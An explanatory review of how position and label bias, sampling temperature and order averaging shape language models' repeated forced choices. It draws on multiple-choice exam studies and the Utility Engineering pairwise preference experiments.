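# Consistency and near-indifference in the repeated choices of weaker language models

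## How a model chooses, and how position enters

A large language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece, predicting at each step what should come next. People use these models to rank job applicants, grade other models' answers and advise on investments, often with instructions that do not settle which option is right. Researchers have therefore begun to measure what models tend to choose in such cases. They usually use forced-choice questions, which list a few options and require the model to name exactly one. In this work, a "preference" is a measurable tendency to choose, and measuring one requires no assumption about whether the model has experiences or moral status.

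When a researcher repeats such a question many times, some models pick the same position in the list regardless of which option is there. Others pick each option about equally often. Studies report both patterns more often in weaker models, and both look like indifference when the results are averaged over the different orderings. How to interpret either pattern depends on how the model produces its answer, and for a one-letter reply that process is simple enough to write down in full.

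### One question, asked both ways

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) offered GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, a choice between a sum of money and a car. The prompt labelled the options A and B and asked for one letter in reply. With $10,000 on offer, GPT-4o answered A when the money came first and B when the car came first, so it consistently chose the money. With $1,000 on offer, it chose the car in both orders. At $3,000 it answered A both times, so it chose whichever option came first. A researcher who asked the $3,000 question in only one order would have recorded a clear preference for the money or for the car, depending on which came first.

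This tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list or its label is called position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for multiple-choice tests as a preference for certain orderings "independent of answer content". Its extreme form is fixed-position choice, as in the $3,000 case. Swapping the options does not show whether the place or the letter is responsible, because the first option is always labelled A. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) separated the two in long lists of up to 160 candidates by reversing the index numbers. The models' answers still clustered near the front, most strongly in the smaller models, so place mattered more than label in those lists. This result may not hold for a two-option prompt, because the letters A and B are far more familiar than an index number in a list of 160.

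### From scores to choice probabilities

Models read and write tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. When a prompt calls for a single letter, the network processes the whole prompt once and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Writing s(i) for the score of token i and t for the temperature, a setting that scales the randomness of the output, the rule is

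P(i) = exp(s(i)/t) ÷ the sum of exp(s(j)/t) over all tokens j.

The relative probability of the two letters depends only on the gap between their scores and the temperature t. The log-odds of answering A (the logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B) equal the gap, s(A) − s(B), divided by t. With a gap of 1, the model answers A 62% of the time at temperature 2, 73% at 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99.9% at 0.1. At temperature zero, the model nearly always gives the answer with the higher score, however small the gap.

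Some probability also goes to tokens that are neither A nor B. Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured how much in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, open models from Alibaba and Google, put practically all their probability on the listed letters, while Meta's Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter elsewhere. Researchers usually exclude these other answers and compute the probability of each option among the valid replies.

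If the developer has published the model's weights, a researcher can obtain that probability by reading the scores from one pass and applying the formula. If the scores are unavailable, the researcher can estimate it by sending the same prompt many times and counting the letters. For a one-token answer, both methods measure the same probability, because each reply is a random draw from the distribution that the scores define, but counting is noisier. Mazeika and colleagues sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1. With ten draws and a true probability near one half, the standard error is about 16 percentage points; a hundred draws would reduce it to 5. Reading the scores works even when the model must then act on its choice. In *Social Priors* (2026), the models had to complete the task they picked, and the researchers took the choice from the probabilities of the two letters at the first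 token.

The equivalence holds only if the sampling uses the same temperature as the calculation and does not cut off unlikely tokens, as some default settings do. It also fails for reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer. That thinking has often determined the answer before the model reaches its final letter, so the scores at that point reflect only one line of thought, and a researcher has to sample whole answers to average over the others. Buchanan and Foster used only non-thinking models that could reply in one token.

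Repeatable choices can still be inconsistent. A model that always answers A would pass a replay test perfectly, but it would pick a different option whenever the order was reversed. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) replayed 493 identical pairwise requests, and the same option won in 98.6% of cases. Reversing the order of the options changed the winner in 8.8% of cases in one of the paper's studies and 8.5% in another.

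### A term for position

Economists describe noisy choice with random utility models, in which each option has a value plus a random disturbance and the chooser takes the highest total. The softmax rule is exactly such a model, as Buchanan and Foster prove, and position fits into it with one more term. Let d be the difference in score that the content of option x earns over option y, and let b be the bonus that goes with first place. Then the log-odds of choosing x are

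(d + b)/t when x comes first, and

(d − b)/t when x comes second.

A negative b means that the model leans toward the second place. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, apply this form to language models that judge pairs of answers, and credit its order term to work on paired comparisons that Davidson and Beaver published in 1977. Half the sum of the two log-odds is d/t, the content signal: the part that follows the option when the order changes. Half their difference is b/t, the position term. (Buchanan and Foster halve a difference to get the content signal, because they record the odds of the letter A rather than the odds of a given option, and the sign reverses on the swap.)

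At temperature zero, the choice depends only on the signs of d + b and d − b. The model picks the same option in both orders if d is larger than b in absolute size, and the same position if b is larger. The car example fits this rule well. Raising the sum to $10,000 or cutting it to $1,000 pushed d past b in one direction or the other, while at $3,000 b was larger. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant A as a sign of indifference, but under this model the two answers at $3,000 show only that d was smaller than b, so GPT-4o may still have leaned somewhat toward the car.

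*Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) gives a small example of this. Option x has a utility of 5, option y has a utility of 5.1, and whichever is listed first gets a bonus of 0.2. Without randomness, the first option always wins, x by 5.2 to 5.1 and y by 5.3 to 5, so the choices look purely positional. With random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction, x wins 62.5% of the time when listed first, while y wins 87.5% of the time when it is first. Over both orders, y takes 62.5% of the choices. Repeated sampling at a higher temperature can therefore reveal a preference that is hidden at temperature zero. However, a very high temperature shrinks both d/t and b/t, which makes the model look even-handed about everything.

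The common remedy for position bias is order averaging, which means presenting each pair in both orders and taking the mean of the two probabilities. Cai and colleagues prove that, under the model above, this never reverses a preference but pulls it toward one half whenever b is not zero. With d = 0.5 at temperature 1 and no position term, the model would choose x 62% of the time. With b = 2 it chooses x 92% of the time in one order and 18% in the other, and the average is 55%. With b = 4 the average drops to 51%, although the content difference has not changed. It would take roughly 470 repetitions in each order to place that 51% two standard errors above one half. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers d = 0.5 in both cases.

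The size of b depends on the model and the material. For three models judging text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates the position term at −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative values mean a lean toward the second place. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) fitted one position term per model on each of two task sets, and for several models the sign changed between the sets. Given two equally attractive options, Mistral Large would take the second about 80% of the time when the options were questions to answer, and the first about 98% of the time when they were professional tasks.

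So b depends on both the model and the kind of question, and it may well vary from pair to pair. Showing every pair in both orders handles this variation, because the half-sum removes each pair's own b. Wang and colleagues instead drew the order at random for each trial and estimated one b over the whole set. Such designs can still identify the position term. If x is shown before y, y before z, and z before x, the three log-odds in favour of the option shown first add up to 3b/t, because the content differences cancel. But the estimate is an average over pairs, so it may be wrong for any single pair.

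### Two patterns with one average

Fixed-position choice contrasts with near-uniform choice, where a model picks each option with about equal probability within each order. With two options, the patterns differ as follows:

| Behaviour | Share of x when x comes first | Share of x when x comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks x | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
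| Picks evenly | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows show the central difficulty of the subject. One model is completely predictable and the other chooses at random, but both score 50% after order averaging, so readers cannot tell them apart if a study publishes only the average. Both are cases of near-indifference, which means a choice probability close to one half after averaging, whatever the cause.

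For the even chooser, both log-odds are zero, so content and position are both negligible at that temperature. For the model that always picks the first option, the counts give infinite log-odds with opposite signs, so their half-sum is undefined and the counts show only that b greatly exceeds d. The scores, if available, can sometimes provide an estimate of the content signal. For example, probabilities of 99.99% and 0.02% would imply a content signal of about 0.35, or a 59% chance of choosing x with the effect of position removed. This calculation relies on the strong assumption that position adds a constant to the log-odds even at extreme probabilities.

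Real indifference can produce either a near coin flip or a fixed-position choice, as Buchanan and Foster's results show. They gave models pairs in which both options were the same investment portfolio, so d was zero by construction. Llama 3.1 8B, the smaller version of the 70B model, split its probability between the labels about 58 to 42 on average. Qwen 3 14B put virtually all of its probability on one label.

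Near-uniform choice can also have more than one source. Content and position may both carry little weight, or the temperature may be high. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) adds another possible source, a model of choice in which a fair coin decides some fraction of the trials and ordinary preferences decide the rest. If the coin decides 80% of trials and the language model would otherwise choose x 90% of the time, x wins 58% of the time. A weak preference on every trial could produce the same rate.

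Averages across questions also mix these patterns. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) sorts comparisons by whether the selecting model picked the same text in both orders or the same position in both. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position in 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions. When it chose the same text in both orders, it chose the model-written one 83% of the time, compared with 63% over all valid trials. A reader who saw only the 63% would think the model had a mild preference on every item, when it had a strong preference on some and answered by position on most.

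### Fresh prompts and running sequences

Researchers can repeat a question in two ways. In the independent design, each repetition is a new session containing only the question, so nothing carries over from one answer to the next. Buchanan and Foster isolated each query this way, and Yin and colleagues treated each answer at temperature 1 as an independent sample. The share of A answers then estimates the fixed probability that softmax assigns to A for that prompt.

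In a sequential design, the model sees its earlier choices, and sometimes their results, before each new question, so every round is a different prompt with different scores. A model might repeat its last answer because the transcript is full of that answer, or it might alternate to vary its answers. A model that always alternated between A and B would choose each 50% of the time, as a coin would, even though each single choice was nearly certain. The overall share of each answer therefore doesn't estimate the probability of any single choice, and the analysis has to include the order of the choices.

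### Coherence, strength and capability

In studies that compare many options in pairs, preference coherence is the degree to which the choices fit a single ranking. A cycle, in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, cannot fit one ranking, so researchers often measure coherence by how rare cycles are among triplets of options. Preference strength is the average distance of the choice probabilities from one half, and it runs from 0 for a coin flip to 0.5 for complete certainty.

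Position bias alone can produce cycles. If a model always picks the first option and is shown x before y, y before z and z before x, its choices form a cycle. If the order is random for each pair, a quarter of that model's triplets will cycle, the same rate as for a model that chooses at random. Weak preferences can also produce cycles when each pair is sampled only once. If a model has a consistent ranking but picks the higher-ranked option 90% of the time, 9% of its triplets will cycle. At 55%, almost 25% will. A fall in cycles from weaker to stronger models may therefore reflect less position bias or firmer preferences, with no change in how coherent the underlying values are. Wang and colleagues count cycles in the observed choices, which position still affects, but compute preference strength from fitted probabilities with the position term removed, so one measure can change without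 the other.

Capability means a model's score on a general benchmark or index, which varies by study. Mazeika and colleagues used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Wang and colleagues used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index instead, because many of their models scored too close to the top of MMLU to be told apart. Their twenty models score from 12 (Llama 3.1 8B) to 57 (GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) on that index.

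"Weaker" is relative to an index and a date, so the same model may count as strong in one experiment and weak in a later one. Llama 3.3 70B was among the larger open models that Mazeika and colleagues tested. Eighteen months later, it scores 14 in Wang and colleagues' list, second from the bottom. All the models in the older study date from 2024 or before, and developers have since released stronger models than any in the newer study.

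## Multiple-choice tests and surveys

Position bias is easier to measure on exam questions than on questions about preferences, because exam questions have an answer key. Nobody knows in advance how strongly a model should favour one investment over another, so it is hard to tell how much of a lopsided result comes from the content. With an exam, researchers can move the correct answer to any place in the list and count how often the model still chooses it. Experiments of this kind from 2023 and 2024, on models much weaker than today's, provide much of the evidence on why a model defaults to a particular answer letter.

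### Moving the correct answer

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 19 open models on three exams. The open models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. MMLU and ARC-Challenge have four options per question, and CommonsenseQA has five. For the open models, the researchers took the letter with the highest probability as the answer. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature zero.

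Llama 30B, an early open model from Meta, scored 53.1% on MMLU with the answers in their published order, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.2%. When researchers moved every correct answer to A, Llama 30B rose to 68.2% and overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fell to 65.3%. With every correct answer at D, Llama 30B scored 41.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned toward C instead, and its score ranged from 60.9% to 74.2% depending on which letter held the correct answers.

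To compare models, Zheng and colleagues computed each model's recall for each letter, which is the share of questions it got right when that letter was the correct answer. They measured imbalance as the standard deviation of these recalls, in percentage points. A model that always answered A on a four-option test would have an imbalance above 40.

On MMLU the imbalance fell with size in the Llama 2 models, from 23.0 at 7B to 7.5 at 13B and 4.1 at 70B. It changed little across the chat versions of the same models, at 13.5, 14.3 and 12.8, although their accuracy rose from 46% to 59%. In the Vicuna 1.3 family, the smallest model had the least imbalance. The link between imbalance and weakness is clearest among the weakest models. Falcon 7B and its instruction-tuned version scored no better than chance on MMLU and had imbalances of 24.2 and 28.7.

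### Letter or place

These figures could reflect a preference for certain letters or for certain positions, so Zheng and colleagues tried two changes to separate them. In one, they shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C. Each letter then appears in every position, and any imbalance between letters must come from the letters. In the other, they removed the labels and had the model choose an option's text, which leaves only position. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, shuffling barely changed the imbalance (5.5 to 5.1), while removing the labels cut it to 1.0. Across all 20 models, removing the labels lowered the average imbalance by 6.4 points. The researchers concluded that letters were the main cause and that position had a smaller, irregular effect. In Llama 2 13B, the imbalance rose from 7.5 to 9.6 without labels, perhaps because the two biases had partly cancelled each other.

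In this comparison, removing the labels also changed the scoring for the open models. The researchers compared the length-adjusted probabilities of whole option texts instead of the probabilities of single letters, so some of the improvement may come from the new scoring method.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the one-letter reply and randomising each option's letter and position independently, so a question about a person's sex might list "B. Male, A. Female". They tested a set of older open models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, on 3,000 random arrangements of each question. Biases toward the letter A and toward the first position were both statistically significant on most questions. The letter bias was generally stronger, particularly in models with fewer than a few billion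 parameters, and the position bias shrank more as models grew.

The balance between label bias and place bias depends on which letters the prompt uses. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced A, B and so on with letters of similar frequency in English, such as R, S and N, label bias declined somewhat, while place bias, such as a preference for the first option, increased substantially in models of every size.

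Later tests have not always separated a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four places in an exam for teachers and found that some models avoided D, but D was always last, so they could have been avoiding either the letter or the last place. The overall scores hardly changed because the correct answers were already spread almost evenly over the letters, which can hide such a preference.

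Position can also affect choices when the options have no labels. For the self-published audit *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, Alonso (2026) asked 42 models to choose between ordinary words such as "river" and "forest". With the two orders balanced, the models picked the first word 67.5% of the time. They also preferred certain words, choosing "sweet" over "bitter" in 91% of trials. Across all prompts, including some that opened with a suggestive sentence, models that Alonso classed as small picked the first word 61.0% of the time, compared with 60.4% for those he classed as flagships. He did not base these classes on a benchmark, so the comparison is weak evidence about capability.

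### Survey answers after randomisation

In their main experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave 43 models, ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter, then calculated the normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the probability falls on one answer and 1 when it is spread evenly.

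The entropy of people's answers differs greatly between questions. Respondents divide almost evenly when asked their sex, while most say no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The models' answers had similar entropy on both questions. With the options in their original order, entropy depended mostly on model size and was higher for larger models.

The researchers then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, had an entropy of about 1 on nearly every question, so they showed no visible preference for any answer, whatever their size. The smallest models put most of their probability on A in every order (fixed-position choice), while the larger ones spread it more evenly within each order (closer to near-uniform choice). Averaging made these two patterns look alike.

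An even split is sensible for some questions. The prompts asked about "this person" without describing anyone, so nothing in them favoured male or female. But a model that could express what it had learned about the population should have leaned heavily toward "no" on the question about births. The base models' even split on that question means that the content of the options had little effect on which letter they chose. It doesn't show that they lacked relevant information.

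Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, gave adjusted answers that varied more from question to question, so content had some influence. They still leaned toward A about as strongly as base models did. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Averaging in this way can make a model appear to have opinions. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models' survey answers best matched those of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that these groups' answers to the same surveys were more evenly split than those of other income, political, and religious groups, so any model that split its answers evenly would have resembled them most.

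### Connecting a letter with its text

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to find the right option and then produce the letter beside it. Robinson and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, called this second skill symbol binding and found that models varied greatly in it. OpenAI's Codex, a model for writing code, was good at it and generally answered much more accurately when it chose from a lettered list than when the researchers scored each option's text separately.

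Binding is hard to learn by rote because the link lasts for only one prompt. The letter A may stand for "yellow" in one question and a medical diagnosis in the next, so the network has to build the connection as it processes the text. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) treats deciding and binding as two stages of the computation. For binding, it describes a mechanism that Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2024, in which the network attaches the same abstract identifier to an item and its attribute, then uses the identifier to retrieve one from the other.

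Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, located part of the process by intervening in the network, with a method called activation patching. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a question whose correct answer is at A.
2. Run it on the same question with the correct answer moved to B, and save the network's internal state at the last token after each layer.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the state at one layer with the state saved from the second run.
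4. Check whether the model now answers B, and repeat for every layer.

In Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer open model from the Allen Institute for AI, patching layer 24 switched the answer on a simple colour-matching task. Patching earlier layers did not, and later layers did not undo the switch. The effect came mainly from self-attention, the operation that brings information from earlier tokens into the current one. This is good causal evidence of where the answer letter is selected when the model succeeds, but weaker evidence about failure, because the patching used only questions that the model had answered correctly.

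The most direct intervention on a failure was made in older models. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that Li and Gao (2024) studied GPT-2 models, which tend to choose A when the prompt contains no worked examples, and substantially reduced this tendency by changing a single vector in the network. So in GPT-2, at least, part of the preference for A is a separate component that researchers can weaken directly.

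Wiegreffe and colleagues also converted the states at each layer into letter scores to see how an answer develops. When a prompt used the labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo 7B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B sometimes gave high scores to A, B, C and D first and switched to the listed letters only in late layers. This pattern was observed without an intervention, but it suggests that a preference for the usual answer letters comes first and that binding then corrects it. If so, a weak model may fall back on a letter because the correction is too small, though this explanation is conjecture. *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) proposes training the link between labels and answers directly, with extra weight on the label token where the model gives it a low probability.

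### How a small prior decides the answer

Zheng and colleagues describe a model's preference for a letter as a prior, which is the probability it gives the letter regardless of the text beside it. They assume that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to this prior multiplied by the probability the model gives to the text. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, like the sum of d and b for pairs.

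Suppose the prior gives A 30% and each of the other three letters 23.3%. If the content signal is zero, the model answers A 30% of the time at temperature 1, but every time at temperature zero or when a researcher takes the most probable letter. If the content adds 0.1 to the score of the correct option, the most probable letter is still A, wherever the correct option is placed. The content must add more than 0.25, the logarithm of 30 divided by 23.3, before the model picks the correct option in every position. A constant A may therefore come from a lean of five percentage points above an even 25%, provided that the content signal is weaker still. Interpreting a constant A as indifference is most plausible in this case.

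Zheng and colleagues propose a correction, PriDe, that estimates the prior without an answer key. They take a small sample of questions and rotate the options until each text has appeared beside each letter once. They then average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations. Because every letter has been paired with the same texts, the remaining differences come from the prior, which here includes the effect of position. For all other questions, they divide each letter's probability by its estimated prior. On a four-option test, PriDe with a 5% sample takes 15% more computation than asking each question once, while rotating every question would take four times the original computation. PriDe cut Llama 2 7B's imbalance on MMLU from 23.0 to 5.5 and raised its accuracy from 35.8% to 40.2%.

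PriDe changed 37% of Llama 2 7B's answers, 10% of Llama 2 70B's and 4% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The models had little confidence in most of the answers that changed. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the favoured letter had an average probability of 46% among the changed answers and 86% overall. This is partly a result of the method, since dividing by a fixed and fairly even prior can only reverse a close result. The differences between the models still reflect how many close results each had, and Llama 2 7B, the weakest of the three, had by far the most.

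However, a single prior does not capture every effect of order. Rotating the options on every question changed 15% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, including some with high confidence, so the effect of order on that model evidently varied from question to question.

The source of the prior is less certain. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that models favour A because it often begins English sentences. To test this, they replaced the label B with I, which begins sentences even more often, and small models then favoured I. The result fits the explanation, but the experiment changed only the prompt, not the training data, and "I" is also a natural first word for a reply. Zheng and colleagues found no consistent favourite letter within families of models that shared their training data, which suggests that letter frequency is not the whole cause. They speculate that model size, the order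 of the training data and other settings interact. The two findings are compatible, because the shift to I appeared in small models and Zheng and colleagues tested none with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

### Knowledge that the letter does not show

A model may choose A because it does not know the answer, or because it knows the answer but cannot connect it with a letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues built a task to tell these two cases apart. A typical prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. The prompt already contains the answer, so the model only has to name its letter. Without the lettered list, every model they tested always wrote the correct colour. With it, most still succeeded, but some failed, and those failures can only come from the format. Other models had near-perfect results on colours but much lower scores on MMLU, which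 points to a lack of knowledge.

The exam results from Zheng and colleagues contain similar evidence. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions on which guessing scores about 25%. The last column shows accuracy when the researchers rotated the options and averaged each answer's probability across the rotations.

| Model | Imbalance between letters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by option text | Accuracy averaged over rotations |
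|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.2 | 24.9% | 29.5% | 36.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.4 | 36.0% | 40.7% | 55.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.0 | 62.9% | 53.0% | 66.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.3 | 80.7% | 78.7% | 83.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.3 | 84.3% | 84.9% | 85.0% |

Llama 2 7B gained almost 20 points from averaging, which revealed a considerable content signal on these questions that the letter prior had hidden. Scoring only its most probable letter would have underestimated its knowledge of the material. Falcon 7B gained less and stayed close to guessing, so it probably lacked much of the knowledge as well.

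Scoring the option text is a useful check but not a neutral one, since a text may be probable because its wording is common, whether or not it answers the question. Llama 2 13B scored ten points lower by text than by letter. The method helped more when the prompt included five worked examples. With those examples, Falcon 7B scored 42.2% by text on CommonsenseQA but only 19.8% by letter, about the 20% expected from guessing.

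Researchers can also test chat models by reading the full answers they write. Wang, Ma and colleagues reported in 2024 that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models did not match their written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) compares both measures when the options and wording are changed, and concludes that these models are more robust than first-token tests had suggested. Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason before answering reduced the imbalance on MMLU only from 5.5 to 4.5.

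### Asking the same question ten times

The studies so far changed the order or the labels. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, changed nothing and sent each question ten times. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched, whether or not the answer was correct. On MMLU-Redux, a revised version of MMLU, the share of consistent questions was as follows:

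| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 74% | 49% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |

The drop across each row indicates how far apart the letter scores were. If the choice is between two letters whose scores differ by 2, the model picks the higher-scoring letter in 88% of draws at temperature 1, and the question counts as consistent about two-thirds of the time. At temperature 0.3, the model picks that letter in 99.9% of draws, and the question is almost always consistent. Llama 3 8B must have had small score gaps on many questions, while the three larger models had wide gaps on nearly all of them.

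This is compatible with the earlier finding that weak models keep choosing the same letter, because the same scores can produce both results. The imaginary model with a 30% prior for A and no content signal would answer A on every question at temperature zero, but at 0.3 or above it would almost never give nine matching answers out of ten. Granite 3.1 2B, a base model from IBM, was consistent on 24% of questions at 0.3 and 3% at 1.0. Its choices were nearly uniform at the higher temperature, but it may still have favoured one letter at zero.

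The two groups in the table differ in more than size. At least two of the three larger models are instruction-tuned, and instruction tuning alone raised Llama 3 8B from 53% to 79% at temperature 0.3. The larger models' lead over the instruction-tuned 8B model is much smaller than their lead over the base model. Pinhanez and colleagues also warn that larger models are more likely to have been trained on the test questions, which would make their answers more repeatable.

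Consistent answers were often wrong. DeepSeek LLM 7B was correct on only 55% of the questions it answered consistently at temperature 0.3, and Mixtral on 71%. The researchers never reordered the options, so a model that repeatedly answered C may have been choosing either the option's text or its letter.

On MedQA, a medical exam also used in the study, the original Llama 7B gave consistent answers to about 20% of the 1,273 five-option questions and got none of those right. Letter preference cannot explain this, because a model repeating one letter would have been right on roughly a fifth of those questions by chance. Most likely, some of the repeated answers were not valid letters, for example because the software could not read the reply and recorded the same failure each time.

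## Five hundred outcomes compared in pairs

Preference questions have no answer key, but researchers can check whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. Mazeika and colleagues did this with 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and found that choices were more consistent in models with higher exam scores. They also proposed an explanation for fixed-position choice. An indifferent model may answer A every time because the format gives it no other way to express indifference. Later studies have reused their outcomes and method, and the results do not all support this explanation.

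### From repeated answers to utilities

The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak or ten dollars to a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Each prompt described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and required an answer of A or B. The main experiments covered 18 open and 5 proprietary models. An appendix lists ten more open models, the smallest of which has half a billion parameters.

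Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. Asking about every pair ten times in each order would take about 2.5 million replies per model, so the researchers asked about a selection. They began with random pairs and estimated each outcome's utility, a number for how much the model values it. They then repeatedly added pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, re-estimating the utilities each time. This saves queries but overrepresents close pairs, where the order of the two outcomes is most likely to decide the choice.

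To estimate the utilities, the researchers combined the answers from both orders into one probability per pair and fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. At each comparison, the value of outcome o is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(o) and variance σ²(o), and the outcome with the higher draw wins. If the draws are independent, the probability of choosing x over y is

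P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(k) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below k. Suppose the two means differ by 1. If each outcome has a variance of 0.5, the square root equals 1, and the model chooses the better outcome 84% of the time. If the variance of one outcome rises to 3.5, the square root equals 2, and the figure drops to 69%. The softmax rule, by contrast, applies the same amount of noise to every option at a given temperature.

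The formula has no term for position. If the model always answers A on a pair, that pair enters the data as 50%, and the formula gives exactly 50% only when the two means are equal. The method therefore treats always choosing the same position as equal utility, whatever the reason for the choice.

### Coherence and exam scores

Mazeika and colleagues plotted several measures of coherence against MMLU scores. In models with higher scores, the averaged choice probabilities were further from one half, cycles were rarer, and the fitted utilities predicted more of the held-out comparisons. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three randomly sampled outcomes fell below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that chooses at random.

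These correlations are across models that differ in training data, instruction tuning and age as well as capability. Many of the models also belong to the same few families, so the trends do not show that greater capability caused the greater coherence. MMLU is also a lettered multiple-choice exam. A model that has trouble matching letters to texts will lose marks on it, and the same weakness will make its answers to preference questions depend on position. Some of the correlation may therefore come from skill at answering by letter rather than from differences in the underlying preferences.

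The confidence measure has a similar problem. The researchers averaged over both orders before computing it, so a pair counts as zero confidence when the model always picks the same position. Mazeika and colleagues take the rise in confidence as a sign that order effects become rare in larger models. That is plausible, but confidence would also rise if the position term stayed the same size and the content differences grew.

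Another of their tests doesn't use letters. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. It was more than 60% of the time for the largest models, and 36.6% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. So the largest models' utilities usually predict their answers even when position plays no part. The 8B model's figure may be lower because it lacks stable preferences, or because its letter choices misrepresented them.

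The researchers also repeated the procedure on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini with other labels, including Red and Blue, 1 and 2, and X and Y. The utilities barely changed, which is good evidence that these two models' rankings do not depend on the letters A and B. The result is little help in judging position bias, because each version of the test averaged over both orders, which would cancel most of the effect of a preference for the first option or for a particular label.

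### Always A as a sign of indifference

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues examine the order effects that remained in the strongest models of the time. They sampled five low-confidence pairs for GPT-4o and five for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o often favoured option A in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured option B. Each model's preference held across its low-confidence pairs in general.

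They suggest that a model without a preference still has to name a letter, so it picks the same one whichever order the options appear in. It could also choose between the letters at random. Averaging the two orders gives 50% in either case, which they regard as the right label for indifference.

Mazeika and colleagues point to the comparison between a car and a sum of money, in which GPT-4o answered A in both orders at $3,000 but chose the same outcome in both orders at $1,000 and $10,000. They also fitted the utilities with and without averaging over order. Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to the averaged data predicted held-out comparisons markedly better. Mazeika and colleagues call this strong evidence that order effects are a learned mechanism for indicating neutrality.

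But a constant position term would produce the same improvement without any strategy. Suppose the content differences d are spread evenly between −3 and 3, first place always adds 1 to an option's score, and the order of each pair is random. In a single order, position decides the more frequent answer when d is between −1 and 1, which is a third of the pairs, and it favours the worse option in half of those. Someone who knew every d exactly could then predict only 83% of the winners. After averaging over both orders, the better option wins more than half the time in every pair, so with enough samples the same person could predict all the winners. The fit improves by 17 points, although this imaginary model adds the same bonus on every question, including those where it has a strong preference.

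A better fit after averaging therefore does not show that a model uses A to express indifference. The model may still have a weak preference that position overrides, as with the two options worth 5 and 5.1 in Yin and colleagues' *Fragile Preferences*.

The car example is just as ambiguous. If the position term is constant, GPT-4o would answer A in both orders for a range of sums around the point where the money and the car are equally attractive. The three sums tested show only that this range begins between $1,000 and $3,000 and ends between $3,000 and $10,000. If the value of money grows with the logarithm of the amount, the form that Mazeika and colleagues fit to quantities of other goods, the point of real indifference could be from about $1,700 to $5,500.

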